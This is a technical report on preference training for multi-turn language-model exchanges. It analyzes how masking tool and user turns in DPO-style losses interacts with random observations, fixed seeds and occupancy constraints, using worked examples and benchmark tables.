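Masking takes away the model's ability to imagine a better user, since its predictions of the observations no longer enter the loss. But every exchange in which the model took gamble A now has the same log-ratio, whatever the observation was. The loss can fit only one number to all comparisons between gamble A and the safe action. Call this number d, the difference in log-ratios times beta. If the gamble wins a share p of the comparisons, the average loss is

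```
−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log( 1 − σ(d) )
```

This is smallest when σ(d) = p. The policy therefore fits the average win rate:

```
gamble A, good observation:   0.3 · σ(4)  = 0.3 · 0.982 = 0.295
gamble A, bad observation:    0.7 · σ(−1) = 0.7 · 0.269 = 0.188
average win rate:                                         0.483
fitted value:                 log( 0.483/0.517 )        = −0.07

gamble B, good observation:   0.7 · σ(1)  = 0.7 · 0.731 = 0.512
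gamble B, bad observation:    0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.3 · 0.018 = 0.005
average win rate:                                         0.517
fitted value:                 log( 0.517/0.483 )        = +0.07
```

The masked loss wrongly ranks the good gamble slightly below the safe action and the bad gamble slightly above it. The bound by Xiong and colleagues limits the size of the leftover term but does not give the direction of the error, which differs between the two gambles.

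Luck averages to zero in the rewards, but it no longer cancels once the sigmoid turns rewards into win rates. An exchange with gamble A comes out 3.5 above its expected reward 30% of the time and 1.5 below it 70% of the time, which cancel exactly. Without luck, a gamble worth 0.5 would win 62.2% of its comparisons. Good luck raises this to 98.2%, a gain of 36 percentage points, and bad luck lowers it to 26.9%, a loss of 35 points. The good luck is more than twice as large as the bad luck but changes the win rate by almost the same amount, because a win rate can't go above 100%. Bad luck is also more than twice as common, so the average win rate falls to 48.3%.

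A judge who never made mistakes would increase the error. Gamble A would then win exactly 30% of its comparisons and gamble B 70%, so the fitted values would be −0.85 and +0.85.

Label averaging causes little error when rewards differ little, because the sigmoid is nearly linear near zero. In the kettle exchange, asking the question is worth 0.4 more than giving a refund without asking. The masked loss fits a difference of 0.39, so label averaging does almost no harm there. Optimism bias does more harm, since the unmasked loss fits a difference of 0.49. Both fitted differences are this report's own calculations.

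### Lucky winners

Counting a thousand comparisons between gamble A and the safe action shows what the preferred exchanges look like:

| Observation | Comparisons | Gamble preferred | Safe action preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 300 | 295 | 5 |
| Bad | 700 | 188 | 512 |
| Total | 1,000 | 483 | 517 |

Of the 483 winning exchanges, 295 (61%) had the good observation, compared with the usual 30%. Only 1% of the 517 losing exchanges had it. An engineer who reads the winning exchanges will therefore see the good observation much more often than it will occur in users' conversations with the finished model.

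This selection affects both losses. If the observations count in the loss, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the good answer after the gamble, so the model learns to predict the winners' luck. If the observations are masked, the model doesn't learn this prediction, but the judge's decision still depends on them. The labels therefore still reflect luck, and a lucky win raises the probability of the gamble as much as a deserved one would.

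### How much the errors cost

The table puts the results side by side. The score is what training is supposed to maximize, the expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Correct | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A: value | 0.50 | −0.07 | 2.81 |
| Gamble A: how often the policy takes it | 62% | 48% | 94% |
| Gamble A: score | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Gamble B: value | −0.50 | +0.07 | 0.65 |
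| Gamble B: how often the policy takes it | 38% | 52% | 66% |
| Gamble B: score | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.38 |

Without any training, the reference policy scores 0.25 with gamble A available and −0.25 with gamble B. Training with a biased loss lowered the score for all four policies. The unmasked policy for gamble A earns more reward than the optimal policy because it takes a good gamble more often, but it departs much further from the reference than the reward justifies.

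Masking gives the better score for both gambles, but not for every gamble. A third gamble, which is favorable, gives a reward of +10 one time in five and −1 otherwise. The masked policy takes it only 42% of the time and scores 0.48, while the unmasked policy takes it almost always and scores 0.51. Both score below the reference policy's 0.60.

An engineer can't choose between the losses by how well they fit the data. On comparisons between gamble A and the safe action, the average unmasked loss falls to 0.43, while the masked loss stays at 0.69, the same as guessing. The unmasked model predicts the judge's choices better because it can use the observation, but its policy is worse.

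### When the errors change which action looks best

Many tasks have only two possible rewards, such as a correct or an incorrect final answer. If no further choice follows the observation, neither error can then change the order of the actions (worked here). The unmasked value rises with the probability of success. With rewards of 0 and 1, the masked loss fits this average win rate for action a against action b:

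```
0.5 + 0.23 · ( P(success after a) − P(success after b) )
```

It is above one half exactly when a succeeds more often. The strength of the preference can still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues used rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure, and a beta of about 0.087, which gives a failed program one hundred-thousandth of the weight of a successful one. The following example uses the same settings and was calculated for this report. If one tool works 90% of the time, another works 10% of the time, and the reference policy uses both equally, the optimal policy and the masked policy both use the better tool more than 99.9% of the time. The unmasked policy uses it only 90% of the time, because it chooses each tool in proportion to how often the tool appears among successes, and one success in ten comes from the worse tool.

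With more than two rewards, the masked loss can still rank two actions correctly if luck is symmetric. A gamble that gives +3.5 or −2.5 with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.5, and the masked loss values it at 0.09, which is far too low but still positive. The ranking is also correct if luck has the same distribution for both actions, even an asymmetric one, because the difference between two such draws is symmetric. The masked loss can reverse the order only if the two distributions differ and at least one is asymmetric, as when one action is an asymmetric gamble and the other is safe (worked here). Optimism bias can reverse the order of any two actions, even with symmetric luck, if the worse action's reward varies enough more than the better one's.

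### What changes when the assumptions fail

More data does not help, because it only brings the policy closer to the wrong answer. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of gamble A's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. A sample of that size can't reliably distinguish 48% from 50%, but it clearly rules out the 62% that would give the correct value (calculated here).

Incomplete coverage causes a separate error. Suppose the model could end the exchange in several ways, but the data contain only one closing turn after the good observation. Exchanges with that turn usually win because the user happened to respond well, but the masked loss still raises the turn's probability and lowers the probability of closing turns missing from the data. This can't happen if the data contain every possible closing turn, because their probabilities must sum to one and can't all rise (worked here).

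The unmasked calculation also assumes that the reference model predicts observations correctly. If the model gave gamble A's good observation a probability of only 10%, the gamble would still appear to be worth 1.76. A real training run stops before reaching the ideal solution, and the same network weights produce both the actions and the predicted observations. Some of the updates from lucky wins may change the predictions and leave the actions nearly unchanged, so the bias in practice could be smaller than in the calculation that gave 2.81.

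Label averaging depends most on the assumption that judges respond to what actually happened. A judge who ignored the observation and compared the expected rewards of the two actions would prefer gamble A 62% of the time, and the masked loss would fit the correct value of 0.50. Judges of real conversations may do something in between, such as forgiving a sensible question that got an unhelpful answer. Unless judges compare expected rewards, the gambles need another correction, such as a margin in the loss, an average over several continuations or a regression on rewards.

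## The case for masking observations and assuming fixed transitions

Many tasks need none of these corrections. The two gambles are random by design, but a calculator, a database query or a set of unit tests usually gives fixed transitions. When transitions are fixed, the leftover term is zero, and minimizing the masked M-DPO loss gives the optimal policy.

The loss also takes relatively little compute and memory. M-DPO differs from ordinary DPO only in which tokens it counts, and it needs only the trained policy and the reference policy in memory. Clavier and colleagues count up to five networks in some reinforcement learning methods, which takes a lot of memory when each network has billions of parameters. Xiong and colleagues estimate that repeating their main experiment takes 24 to 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, plus a second machine for collecting data. A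 correction can even do harm when transitions are fixed, because if the true leftover term is zero, any nonzero estimate of it only adds noise to the loss.

A little randomness doesn't ruin the method either. In the kettle exchange, for example, label averaging did almost no harm. An engineer whose users vary no more than that could reasonably decide a value network isn't worth the effort.

### How masking works

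The program that runs the exchange knows which tokens the model wrote and which came from outside. It passes the whole trajectory through both policies, but adds up the log-ratios only where the model was the author:

```
log-ratio of a trajectory
   = Σ_j m_j · [ log π_θ(token j | earlier text) − log π_ref(token j | earlier text) ]

m_j = 1 if the model wrote token j, and 0 if it came from outside
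```

Xiong and colleagues mask observations by setting the label of every token in a user turn to −100. A label is the token the model should have predicted at that position. No token has the number −100, and training software conventionally skips positions with that label. In their format, the Python output is a user turn, so this masks both the math problem and everything the interpreter returns. They mask the same text during the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training.

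Masked observations stay in the context, so training can still teach the model to read a tool's output and act on it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, masks query results because they contain raw database rows that training would otherwise reward the model for memorizing.

The mask has to cover both the trained policy and the reference policy. *MulFeRL* (2026) inserts written feedback on a failed attempt into the context of the next one, and applies the same mask to the trained policy, its previous version and the reference policy. If the mask covered only the trained policy, the reference policy's log-probabilities for the observations would stay in the DPO loss and shift it by an amount that depends on the length of the tool's output and its probability under the reference policy (derived here).

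Current practice is to train only on text the model wrote. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, trains on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and masks tool results and retrieved passages. Some inserted text is easy to mistake for the model's own reasoning. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine. When a model's turn contains neither a search nor an answer, their program inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The rule excludes this text from the loss because the program wrote it.

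### Masked and unmasked DPO on math problems

Xiong and colleagues compared masked with unmasked DPO on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on solutions that use Python, then did preference training with 60,000 problems derived from the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems). A model had up to six rounds per problem and could run code or give its final answer in each round.

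A program sampled 30 solutions for each problem, checked their final answers without human judges, and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. Some models had memorized answers and gave them even though their code had just failed, so the researchers removed those solutions from the winners. Training ran in three iterations, each with about 15,000 to 20,000 pairs.

The unmasked baseline, iterative single-turn DPO, also counts the interpreter's output in the loss. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

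| Model | GSM8K, unmasked | GSM8K, masked | MATH, unmasked | MATH, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 81.7 | 83.9 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 79.1 | 81.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 85.2 | 86.3 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Masking improved all eight results, by about 2 percentage points on average. It also improved all eight results with KTO, a related method that learns from single responses labeled good or bad, but only by about 1 point. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points (calculated here, treating the two scores as independent). The 1.1-point gain for Gemma-2 could therefore be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for sixteen gains out of sixteen, even though the comparisons share test problems and starting models. The choice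 of reference policy also mattered. M-DPO with a reference policy that stayed fixed across iterations brought Gemma-1.1 to only 79.9 and 48.0, below the unmasked baseline.

Masking helps even with a repeatable interpreter, because the model runs code to get results it can't predict. If the reference policy could predict the output perfectly, the observation's log-ratio would be zero and the masked and unmasked losses would have the same solution. Xiong and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the interpreter's messages harms reasoning. They mention badly written code that produced long, abnormal output, which the unmasked loss then trained the model to predict.

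The algebra suggests another cause. The unmasked loss depends on the total log-ratio, which training can raise without improving the model's decisions. For example, if beta is 0.1 and a winning solution contains 100 tokens of Python output, making each of those tokens 10.5% more probable raises the implied reward by about 1 (calculated for this report), even though the model would write the same code as before. With the mask, the implied reward can rise only if the model's own turns become more probable.

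The code almost always determined the interpreter's output, so the leftover term was about zero in these experiments. The gain is good evidence for masking but does not show whether it works with random users. Xiong and colleagues call the masked loss biased when observations are stochastic, and in their conclusion they describe the method as "not directly applicable" to more complex and stochastic environments, or to opponents that change their behavior.

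### Masking in reinforcement learning

The largest published gains from masking come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from preference pairs. Jin and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded final answers that exactly matched the correct one. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% when they masked the retrieved passages and 34.3% when they did not. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with masking and 26.2% without, though it did slightly better without masking on the two datasets where it scored lowest.

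*ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller effect with a simulated search engine. Masking the documents raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 34.5% to 36.1% but did not change its score on two of the seven datasets.

These results support masking, but they can't show that M-DPO works with random observations, because the mask has a different standing in reinforcement learning. The policy affects the expected reward only through the factors π in the trajectory's probability. The gradient of the expected reward, which is the direction in which training should change the network's weights, therefore contains only the model's own turns (a standard result, in the notation used here):

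```
gradient of E( u(τ) )  =  E( u(τ) · Σ_h gradient of log π_θ(a_h|s_h) )
```

In reinforcement learning, masking observations gives the exact gradient however random the user or tool is. The gradient uses the plain average of rewards, so gamble A counts at its correct value. M-DPO uses the same mask but learns from win rates. In DPO, masking prevents optimism bias but does not remove label averaging.

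The gains from masking may also have more than one cause. In *SSRL* (2025), the model answers its own search queries from memory, and masking the "retrieved" text it writes still improved the results. The usual explanation, that training should not reinforce text the model never chose, can't account for this. Some of the benefit in the other experiments may come from steadier training.

Masking the model's own text, however, changes what the model is trained to achieve. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) derives the difference between the gradients with and without such a mask. The difference is zero only if the omitted tokens' gradients are uncorrelated with how well the trajectory did compared with others, which is generally not the case. *R-Search* (2025) avoids this problem by masking the retrieved documents but training on the evidence that the model writes down from them. The reason to leave the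 model's own text unmasked is even stronger in M-DPO, because the reward identity requires the log-ratios of all the model's turns.

### Fixed transitions in theory

Fixed transitions also allow strong guarantees. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses and judges keep comparing them. If the starting model rarely gives the best response, ordinary online DPO may need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/beta to find it. Xie and colleagues add a loss term that lowers the probability of responses the starting model already gives, which pushes the policy to try others. They prove that, with this term, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimum grows only about as fast as 1/ε².

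The proof covers any task in which the starting state may be random but every later transition is fixed. Working with a Python interpreter fits this description, as does writing a single response. The guarantee therefore extends to many tools, and the engineer doesn't need to know or model their transitions in advance.

The proof depends on an equation that also holds for imperfect policies. Let f be any estimate of Q, and let π_f and V_f be the policy and values computed from it. The Bellman error at a turn is f minus the sum of the reward at that turn and the expected V_f of the next state.

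```
fixed transitions:
   beta Σ_h log( π_f(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) )
      = u(τ) − V_f(s_1) + Σ_h (Bellman error at turn h)

random transitions:
   the same, minus Σ_h [ V_f(s_{h+1}) − E( V_f(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ) ]
```

The first equation is theirs, rewritten in the notation used here. We derived the second by following the same steps without assuming fixed transitions. With fixed transitions, a gap between the log-ratios and the rewards of two trajectories can come only from Bellman errors, so fitting preferences is a way of learning Q. With random transitions, the extra sum remains even if f is exactly right, and we can't tell from a single trajectory whether a gap came from a bad estimate or from chance.

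Xie and colleagues believe the DPO objective is unsuitable for stochastic dynamics without further changes, because the reward identity no longer holds for each trajectory. They also note that fixed transitions let them avoid the double-sampling problem. When the next state is random, measuring a squared Bellman error generally requires two independent next states from the same history and action, and a recorded conversation has only one.

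Later theoretical work made the same assumption. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the identity from Xie and colleagues to combine an existing preference dataset with new comparisons. Bose, Xiong and colleagues justify the identity by treating each token as an action, as Rafailov and colleagues do. This justification works while the model is writing, but not when a user replies mid-trajectory.

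Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for random and unknown transitions, but it applies to a different algorithm, which estimates both the reward and the observation probabilities and then computes the policy backwards from the last turn. Their practical version replaces these steps with M-DPO or its KTO counterpart. The theorem therefore shows that learning from preferences is possible when user responses are random, but not that the masked loss can achieve it.

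### Dialogues in which the user varies

Engineers have nevertheless applied the masked loss to conversations with users. In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide when to call a tool, when to first ask the user for missing details, and when to explain that no suitable tool exists. Both dialogues in a pair start from the same request, but the later user turns differ because the model asks different questions or none. Jung and colleagues mask all user turns.

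Their 16,794 pairs come from an existing dataset of tool calls. They used ChatGPT to remove details from some requests and to write the questions and answers that would supply those details. If a request lacks a required detail, the preferred dialogue asks for it, and the rejected one calls the tool with an invented value or asks for only some of the missing details. If the request is complete, the preferred dialogue calls the tool immediately, and the rejected one asks unnecessary questions.

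Jung and colleagues also changed the loss. The preferred dialogue is usually longer in pairs about missing details, and the rejected dialogue is always longer in pairs about unavailable tools, so a plain sum over turns would favor one side for its length. They give the turns weights that add up to one and subtract a fixed margin from the difference between the two dialogues. The margin is the same for every pair, so it can't correct for the leftover term, which depends on how each exchange went.

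On a separate benchmark, they report improving on their baseline by 44% in gathering information and by 9.6% in declining impossible requests. Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred dialogues also improved both skills, but it lowered the model's score for correct tool calls by 45%. DPO without the weights and the margin gave similar improvements without that drop, which suggests that the rejected dialogues matter.

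This is the best evidence here that the masked loss can be useful when users vary, but the labels make the task easier than it looks. Jung and colleagues choose the winning dialogue by the path the model took, so a dialogue that asks for a missing date beats one that invents it, whatever date the user then gives. Since the observation doesn't affect the label, luck can't change the win rate, and label averaging doesn't arise (derived here). A judge who scored the finished conversations might prefer the dialogue that guessed if the user in the other one lost patience with the question and left.

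### Fixing the simulator's random seed

When the user is another language model, one way to make the transitions fixed is to reuse the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator the simulator uses to draw its replies. With the same seed, history and software, the simulator gives the same reply every time, so the leftover term seems to vanish.

It vanishes only if the policy is given the seed. In gamble A, with beta at 1 and the safe action as the alternative, the gamble always gives +4 under some seeds, and the best policy then takes it 98% of the time. Under the other seeds it always gives −1, and the best policy takes it 27% of the time. The finished model isn't given a seed when it talks to real users, so it must take the gamble with the same probability in both cases, and the correct probability is 62%.

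If the engineer fixes one seed for all of training, the simulated world is deterministic and M-DPO solves it correctly, but each user in that world has only one possible reply. If the model can memorize what happens after each training prompt, it learns the outcomes that seed happened to produce. Otherwise, it generalizes over many prompts with different draws, and the loss fits the average win rate as before.

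Using the same seed for both trajectories in a pair, but changing it between pairs, doesn't help with this gamble either. The safe action gives 0 under every seed, so the gamble still wins 48.3% of its comparisons. A policy given the seed would take the gamble equally often when averaged over seeds (0.3 × 98.2% + 0.7 × 26.9%). The masked loss thus trains a policy that gambles at this same overall rate but can't adjust its choice to the seed. It earns an average reward of 0.24, compared with 0.99 for the policy given the seed (all seed calculations are worked here).

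*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with written hints. Su and colleagues trained agents to match the token probabilities that the same model produces when it has a task-specific instruction in its context. Without the instruction, one trained agent imitated the short, confident style of the informed solution but called the wrong function and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, agents trained this way did worse than the untrained model. The paper did not study random seeds, but the problem is of the same kind, because a model can't learn to reproduce decisions that depend on information it will never see.

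Sharing randomness within a pair does help when luck affects both trajectories equally. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 more than another with every user, but half of the users are irritable and lower the reward of any conversation by 3. If both trajectories face the same kind of user, the better action wins 62% of the time and the loss fits the correct difference of 0.50. If each trajectory gets its own random user, the better action wins 57% of the time and the loss fits a difference of only 0.29 (calculated for this report).

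Using the same seed may not be enough to give two conversations with a language-model simulator the same randomness. Once the model's turns differ, the simulator applies the same random numbers to different word probabilities, and its replies can diverge completely. It is better to give both simulated users the same hidden goal and temperament.

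## The case for changing the constraint or the compared segment

Giving two simulated users the same goal makes a comparison fairer but leaves the loss unchanged. Other researchers have changed the loss because they believe ordinary DPO fails in every multi-turn task, even when observations aren't random. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose DMPO, which constrains how often the model reaches each situation and takes each action there. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) accept this diagnosis but instead compare short segments of equal length that follow a shared history.

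### Whether the normalizer cancels

The two trajectories in a pair pass through different states, each with its own normalizer Z(s), and Shi and colleagues conclude that these normalizers can't cancel. They start from the first formula below, which here includes the beta that they leave out:

```
Shi and colleagues:    π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( r(s, a)/beta ) / Z(s)

multi-turn optimum:    π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/beta ) / Z(s)
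```

The first formula uses the immediate reward r, which is correct if the exchange ends after one turn. In a longer exchange, it describes a policy that ignores everything after the current turn. If the only reward comes at the end, r is zero on every earlier turn, so this policy matches the reference policy until the last turn (derived here). Its normalizers don't cancel, but training should find a different policy.

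Rafailov and colleagues point out that the original DPO derivation assumes Q equals the reward, which is no longer true when other actions follow. Once Q replaces the reward, the values telescope if transitions are fixed, even if the two trajectories differ in length.

Shi and colleagues use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Discounting doesn't stop the cancellation either. If γ applies to both the reward and the KL penalty, and transitions are fixed, then (worked here, with turns numbered from t = 0 to T − 1 as in their paper)

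```
r(s_t, a_t)        = beta log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_t) − γ V(s_{t+1})

Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) = beta Σ_t γ^t log( π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_0)
```

Each log-ratio has weight γ^t. *TIS-DPO* (2024), which assigns different weights to different tokens, contains a similar derivation. It turns a Bradley-Terry model of discounted rewards into one of discounted advantages, using the fact that adding a token to a text is a deterministic transition. If γ applies only to the reward, not to the penalty, the values still cancel and all log-ratios have equal weight (derived here).

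The claim that DPO fails in every multi-turn task is therefore too broad. Shi and colleagues even define the transition as a function that gives one next state for each state and action, the case where M-DPO is exact. Xiong and colleagues are correct in their narrower claim that the loss is no longer justified when observations are random. Rahme and Adams made the same distinction in 2019, when they found it straightforward to construct a normalizer for a deterministic process but not for a stochastic one, where the environment adds its own randomness to the agent's.

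### A constraint on state-action pairs

DMPO could still be a useful remedy for random observations, even though its authors gave the wrong reason for it. It uses the state-action occupancy measure d_π(s, a), which is the share of all turns on which a model with policy π is in state s and takes action a. Later turns count less, according to γ. The objective is

```
maximize over π:   E over d_π of r(s, a)  −  beta · KL( d_π ‖ d_ref )
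```

Shi and colleagues apply the single-turn solution to this distribution:

```
d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp( r(s, a)/beta ) / Z
```

Z now sums over every pair of state and action, so it is one constant for the whole task. Solving for r gives each turn a reward of beta times the log of the occupancy ratio, plus beta log Z. Over a trajectory of T turns, the discounted log Z terms add up to beta log Z · (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total by (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). This length normalization leaves the same beta log Z term in both trajectories, so it cancels when they are compared.

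A state contains the full history, so only one path leads to it. The observation probabilities on that path cancel in the occupancy ratio, just as they do for whole trajectories, and leave the product of the policy ratios on all turns so far. The log-ratio of the first turn therefore appears in the sum for every turn, and that of the last turn appears only once. Collecting the terms gives an M-DPO loss in which each log-ratio has a weight:

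```
weight of turn t = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)
```

The paper prints this weight without the factor γ^t. The omission reverses the effect of γ, as a trajectory of five turns shows (calculated for this report):

| Turn | Derived, γ = 0.9 | Derived, γ = 0.5 | Printed, γ = 0.9 | Printed, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
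| Third | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Fifth | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Shi and colleagues write that a smaller γ reduces the weight of later turns, and that only the first turn counts when γ is 0. Both statements are true of the derived weights but not the printed ones. Kong and colleagues repeat the printed version, so anyone implementing DMPO should rederive the weights.

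### Whether any policy can reach the claimed optimum

The model can reach a state only as often as earlier actions and observations lead there, so training cannot set the frequency of each state-action pair separately, as the formula for d* assumes.

This causes trouble even with fixed observations. Suppose that an exchange has two turns. The reference policy chooses a good or a bad opening with equal probability and then writes a standard closing turn. The closing turn earns a reward of 1 after the good opening and 0 after the bad one. With beta at 1 and γ close to 1, the frequencies are as follows (worked here):

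| Share of all turns | Reference policy | Claimed optimum | Best reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening | 25.0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Closing turn after it | 25.0% | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| Bad opening | 25.0% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| Closing turn after it | 25.0% | 17.5% | 18.9% |

No policy can produce the claimed optimum, because every closing turn must follow an opening. The formula also leaves the two openings equally common, although one is better, because both have an immediate reward of zero. The formula for the policy has the same error.

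Shi and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that the optimum may be unreachable for some rewards because each new state must combine the old state, the action and the observation. They say that, in general, no loss can "rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic multi-turn environments. They call DMPO a good approximation that is exact in many cases, but they don't say which.

Some of these cases can be worked out. Because only one path leads to each state, the KL divergence between the occupancy measures equals a weighted sum of the ordinary penalties (derived here):

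```
KL( d_π ‖ d_ref ) = Σ_t (weight of turn t) · E( KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) )
```

The weights are those derived above, so DMPO's objective is the usual objective with a smaller beta on later turns. If transitions are fixed and all trajectories have the same length, the values cancel as before. The DMPO loss with the derived weights then gives the best reachable policy if judges compare the discounted, length-normalized rewards. This is a better argument for the loss than the unreachable formula from which Shi and colleagues obtained it.

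DMPO doesn't extend to random observations, because the leftover term remains. In this report's calculation for gambles A and B, DMPO fits the same wrong values as M-DPO, because the opening turn always has a weight of 1 and the standard closing turn has a log-ratio of zero.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* uses the same kind of constraint but accounts for the transitions with Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that enforce them. In its solution, the advantage replaces the immediate reward, so the frequency of an action also reflects what follows it. Eliminating the multipliers from the loss requires deterministic transitions, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

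Shi and colleagues also expect the occupancy constraint to reduce compounding errors, in which a model trained to imitate experts makes a small mistake, reaches a situation missing from the expert data and then makes worse mistakes. The constraint should favor actions that lead back to the experts' path. This makes sense for a robot, which can return to an earlier position. But a conversation's state includes its whole history, so a model that has made a mistake can't return to a history without that mistake (derived here). A neural network may still treat similar histories alike, so experiments are needed to tell whether DMPO helps in practice.

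### DMPO on agent tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments described in text, and in ALFWorld, it does household tasks. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld also have test tasks of an unseen kind. Each test set contains 134 to 241 tasks, and scores run from 0 to 1.

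The preferred trajectories came from experts, and the rejected ones came from a model fine-tuned on expert trajectories. Some of the model's trajectories repeated actions or contained meaningless words. The noisy setting used these as the rejected trajectories, while the clean setting used the others. The table compares DMPO with DPO applied to whole trajectories. In the clean setting, this baseline is ETO, a 2024 method by Song and others that repeatedly collects new trajectories and uses the same loss as M-DPO.

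| Setting and model | Task | DPO or ETO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Llama-2-7B | WebShop | 0.698 ± 0.003 | 0.701 ± 0.003 |
| | ScienceWorld, seen | 0.685 ± 0.004 | 0.724 ± 0.005 |
| | ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.611 ± 0.003 | 0.617 ± 0.002 |
| Noisy, Llama-2-7B | WebShop | 0.641 ± 0.002 | 0.666 ± 0.007 |
| | ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 ± 0.004 | 0.619 ± 0.003 |
| | ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 ± 0.001 | 0.584 ± 0.005 |
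| | ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 ± 0.004 | 0.433 ± 0.004 |
| | ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 ± 0.005 | 0.550 ± 0.004 |
| Noisy, Mistral-7B | WebShop | 0.637 ± 0.007 | 0.643 ± 0.008 |
| | ScienceWorld, seen | 0.700 ± 0.003 | 0.708 ± 0.015 |
| | ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.629 ± 0.008 | 0.651 ± 0.004 |
| | ALFWorld, seen | 0.745 ± 0.004 | 0.742 ± 0.012 |
| | ALFWorld, unseen | 0.883 ± 0.004 | 0.888 ± 0.000 |

DMPO scored higher in 11 of 13 comparisons, but only one gain in the clean setting is large. On seen ALFWorld tasks, it did clearly worse with Llama and about the same with Mistral. The spreads in the noisy setting are across three random seeds and reflect little of the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 194 tasks has a standard error of about 0.02 (calculated here). Both methods were tested on the same tasks, which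 removes part of this uncertainty, but gains of 0.003 or 0.006 could easily be due to chance. DMPO also adds a hyperparameter, γ, and Shi and colleagues tried ten values for it.

DMPO's advantage was clearest when failures were long. Shi and colleagues divided the noisy ScienceWorld data into three equal groups by the length of the rejected trajectory. As length increased, the DPO model's score fell quickly, while the DMPO model's stayed fairly steady. They attribute this to the removal of the normalizer. The weights could also explain it. In M-DPO, a rejected trajectory with 20 turns contributes 20 log-ratios at full weight. With the derived DMPO weights and γ at 0.5, the weights of any trajectory add up to less than 2 (calculated for this report), so a long series of repeated actions can't dominate the loss. This is a practical reason to use DMPO when many failures are long, even if transitions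 are fixed.

### Comparing segments after a shared history

Kong and colleagues worked with conversations, where the other speaker's replies vary. They object to comparing whole sessions for two reasons. First, when two sessions start from scratch, one may score higher because the other speaker behaved differently, so the model can't easily learn from the winner what it should have done. Second, the loss also penalizes good turns in the losing session.

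Their tests use SOTOPIA, in which two language models play characters with private goals. One character might try to persuade an acquaintance to go camping when the acquaintance wants to spend the weekend in the city. GPT-4o rates how well the trained model's character reached its goal (0 to 10) and how the relationship developed (−5 to 5).

SDPO takes sessions with a goal score below 7 as candidates for the losing side of a pair. In each session, GPT-4o finds a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better. The program samples five new continuations from the history before that turn, each running to the end of the session. It keeps the best one if it scores higher than the original and otherwise discards the session. GPT-4o then selects the part of the better session that explains its higher score, starting at the first turn that differs. The program takes an equally long segment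 from the losing session, and the loss counts only the model's own turns in the two segments.

This produced 1,019 pairs. In 89% of them, the segment had three messages, two from the model with one reply between them. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand. On average, they judged GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn correct in 27, wrong in 2 and debatable in the rest.

The two sessions share a history, but luck still affects what happens after the branch, and the selection adds to its effect. Suppose that a new turn is no better than the old one, and that the other speaker gives a helpful reply 30% of the time. With five continuations, the chance that at least one contains a helpful reply is 83% (calculated here), and the program will tend to pick that one. The losing session entered the data because its score was low, so it probably had worse luck than usual. A new attempt would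 tend to score higher even if the model had learned nothing.

Kong and colleagues present the SDPO loss as a rigorous correction of DMPO, but their derivation has a gap. They apply DMPO's formula for d* to the segments and require equal lengths so that the log Z terms cancel. These steps give later turns smaller weights, such as 2 and 1 for a segment with two model turns (worked here), but the SDPO loss weights all turns equally. Equal weights follow from the M-DPO identity if replies are fixed, and that identity doesn't require equal lengths. However, it requires the log-ratios of the turns after the segment, which SDPO leaves out. Omitting them does little harm if the rest of the session consists of pleasantries, which training has little reason to change.

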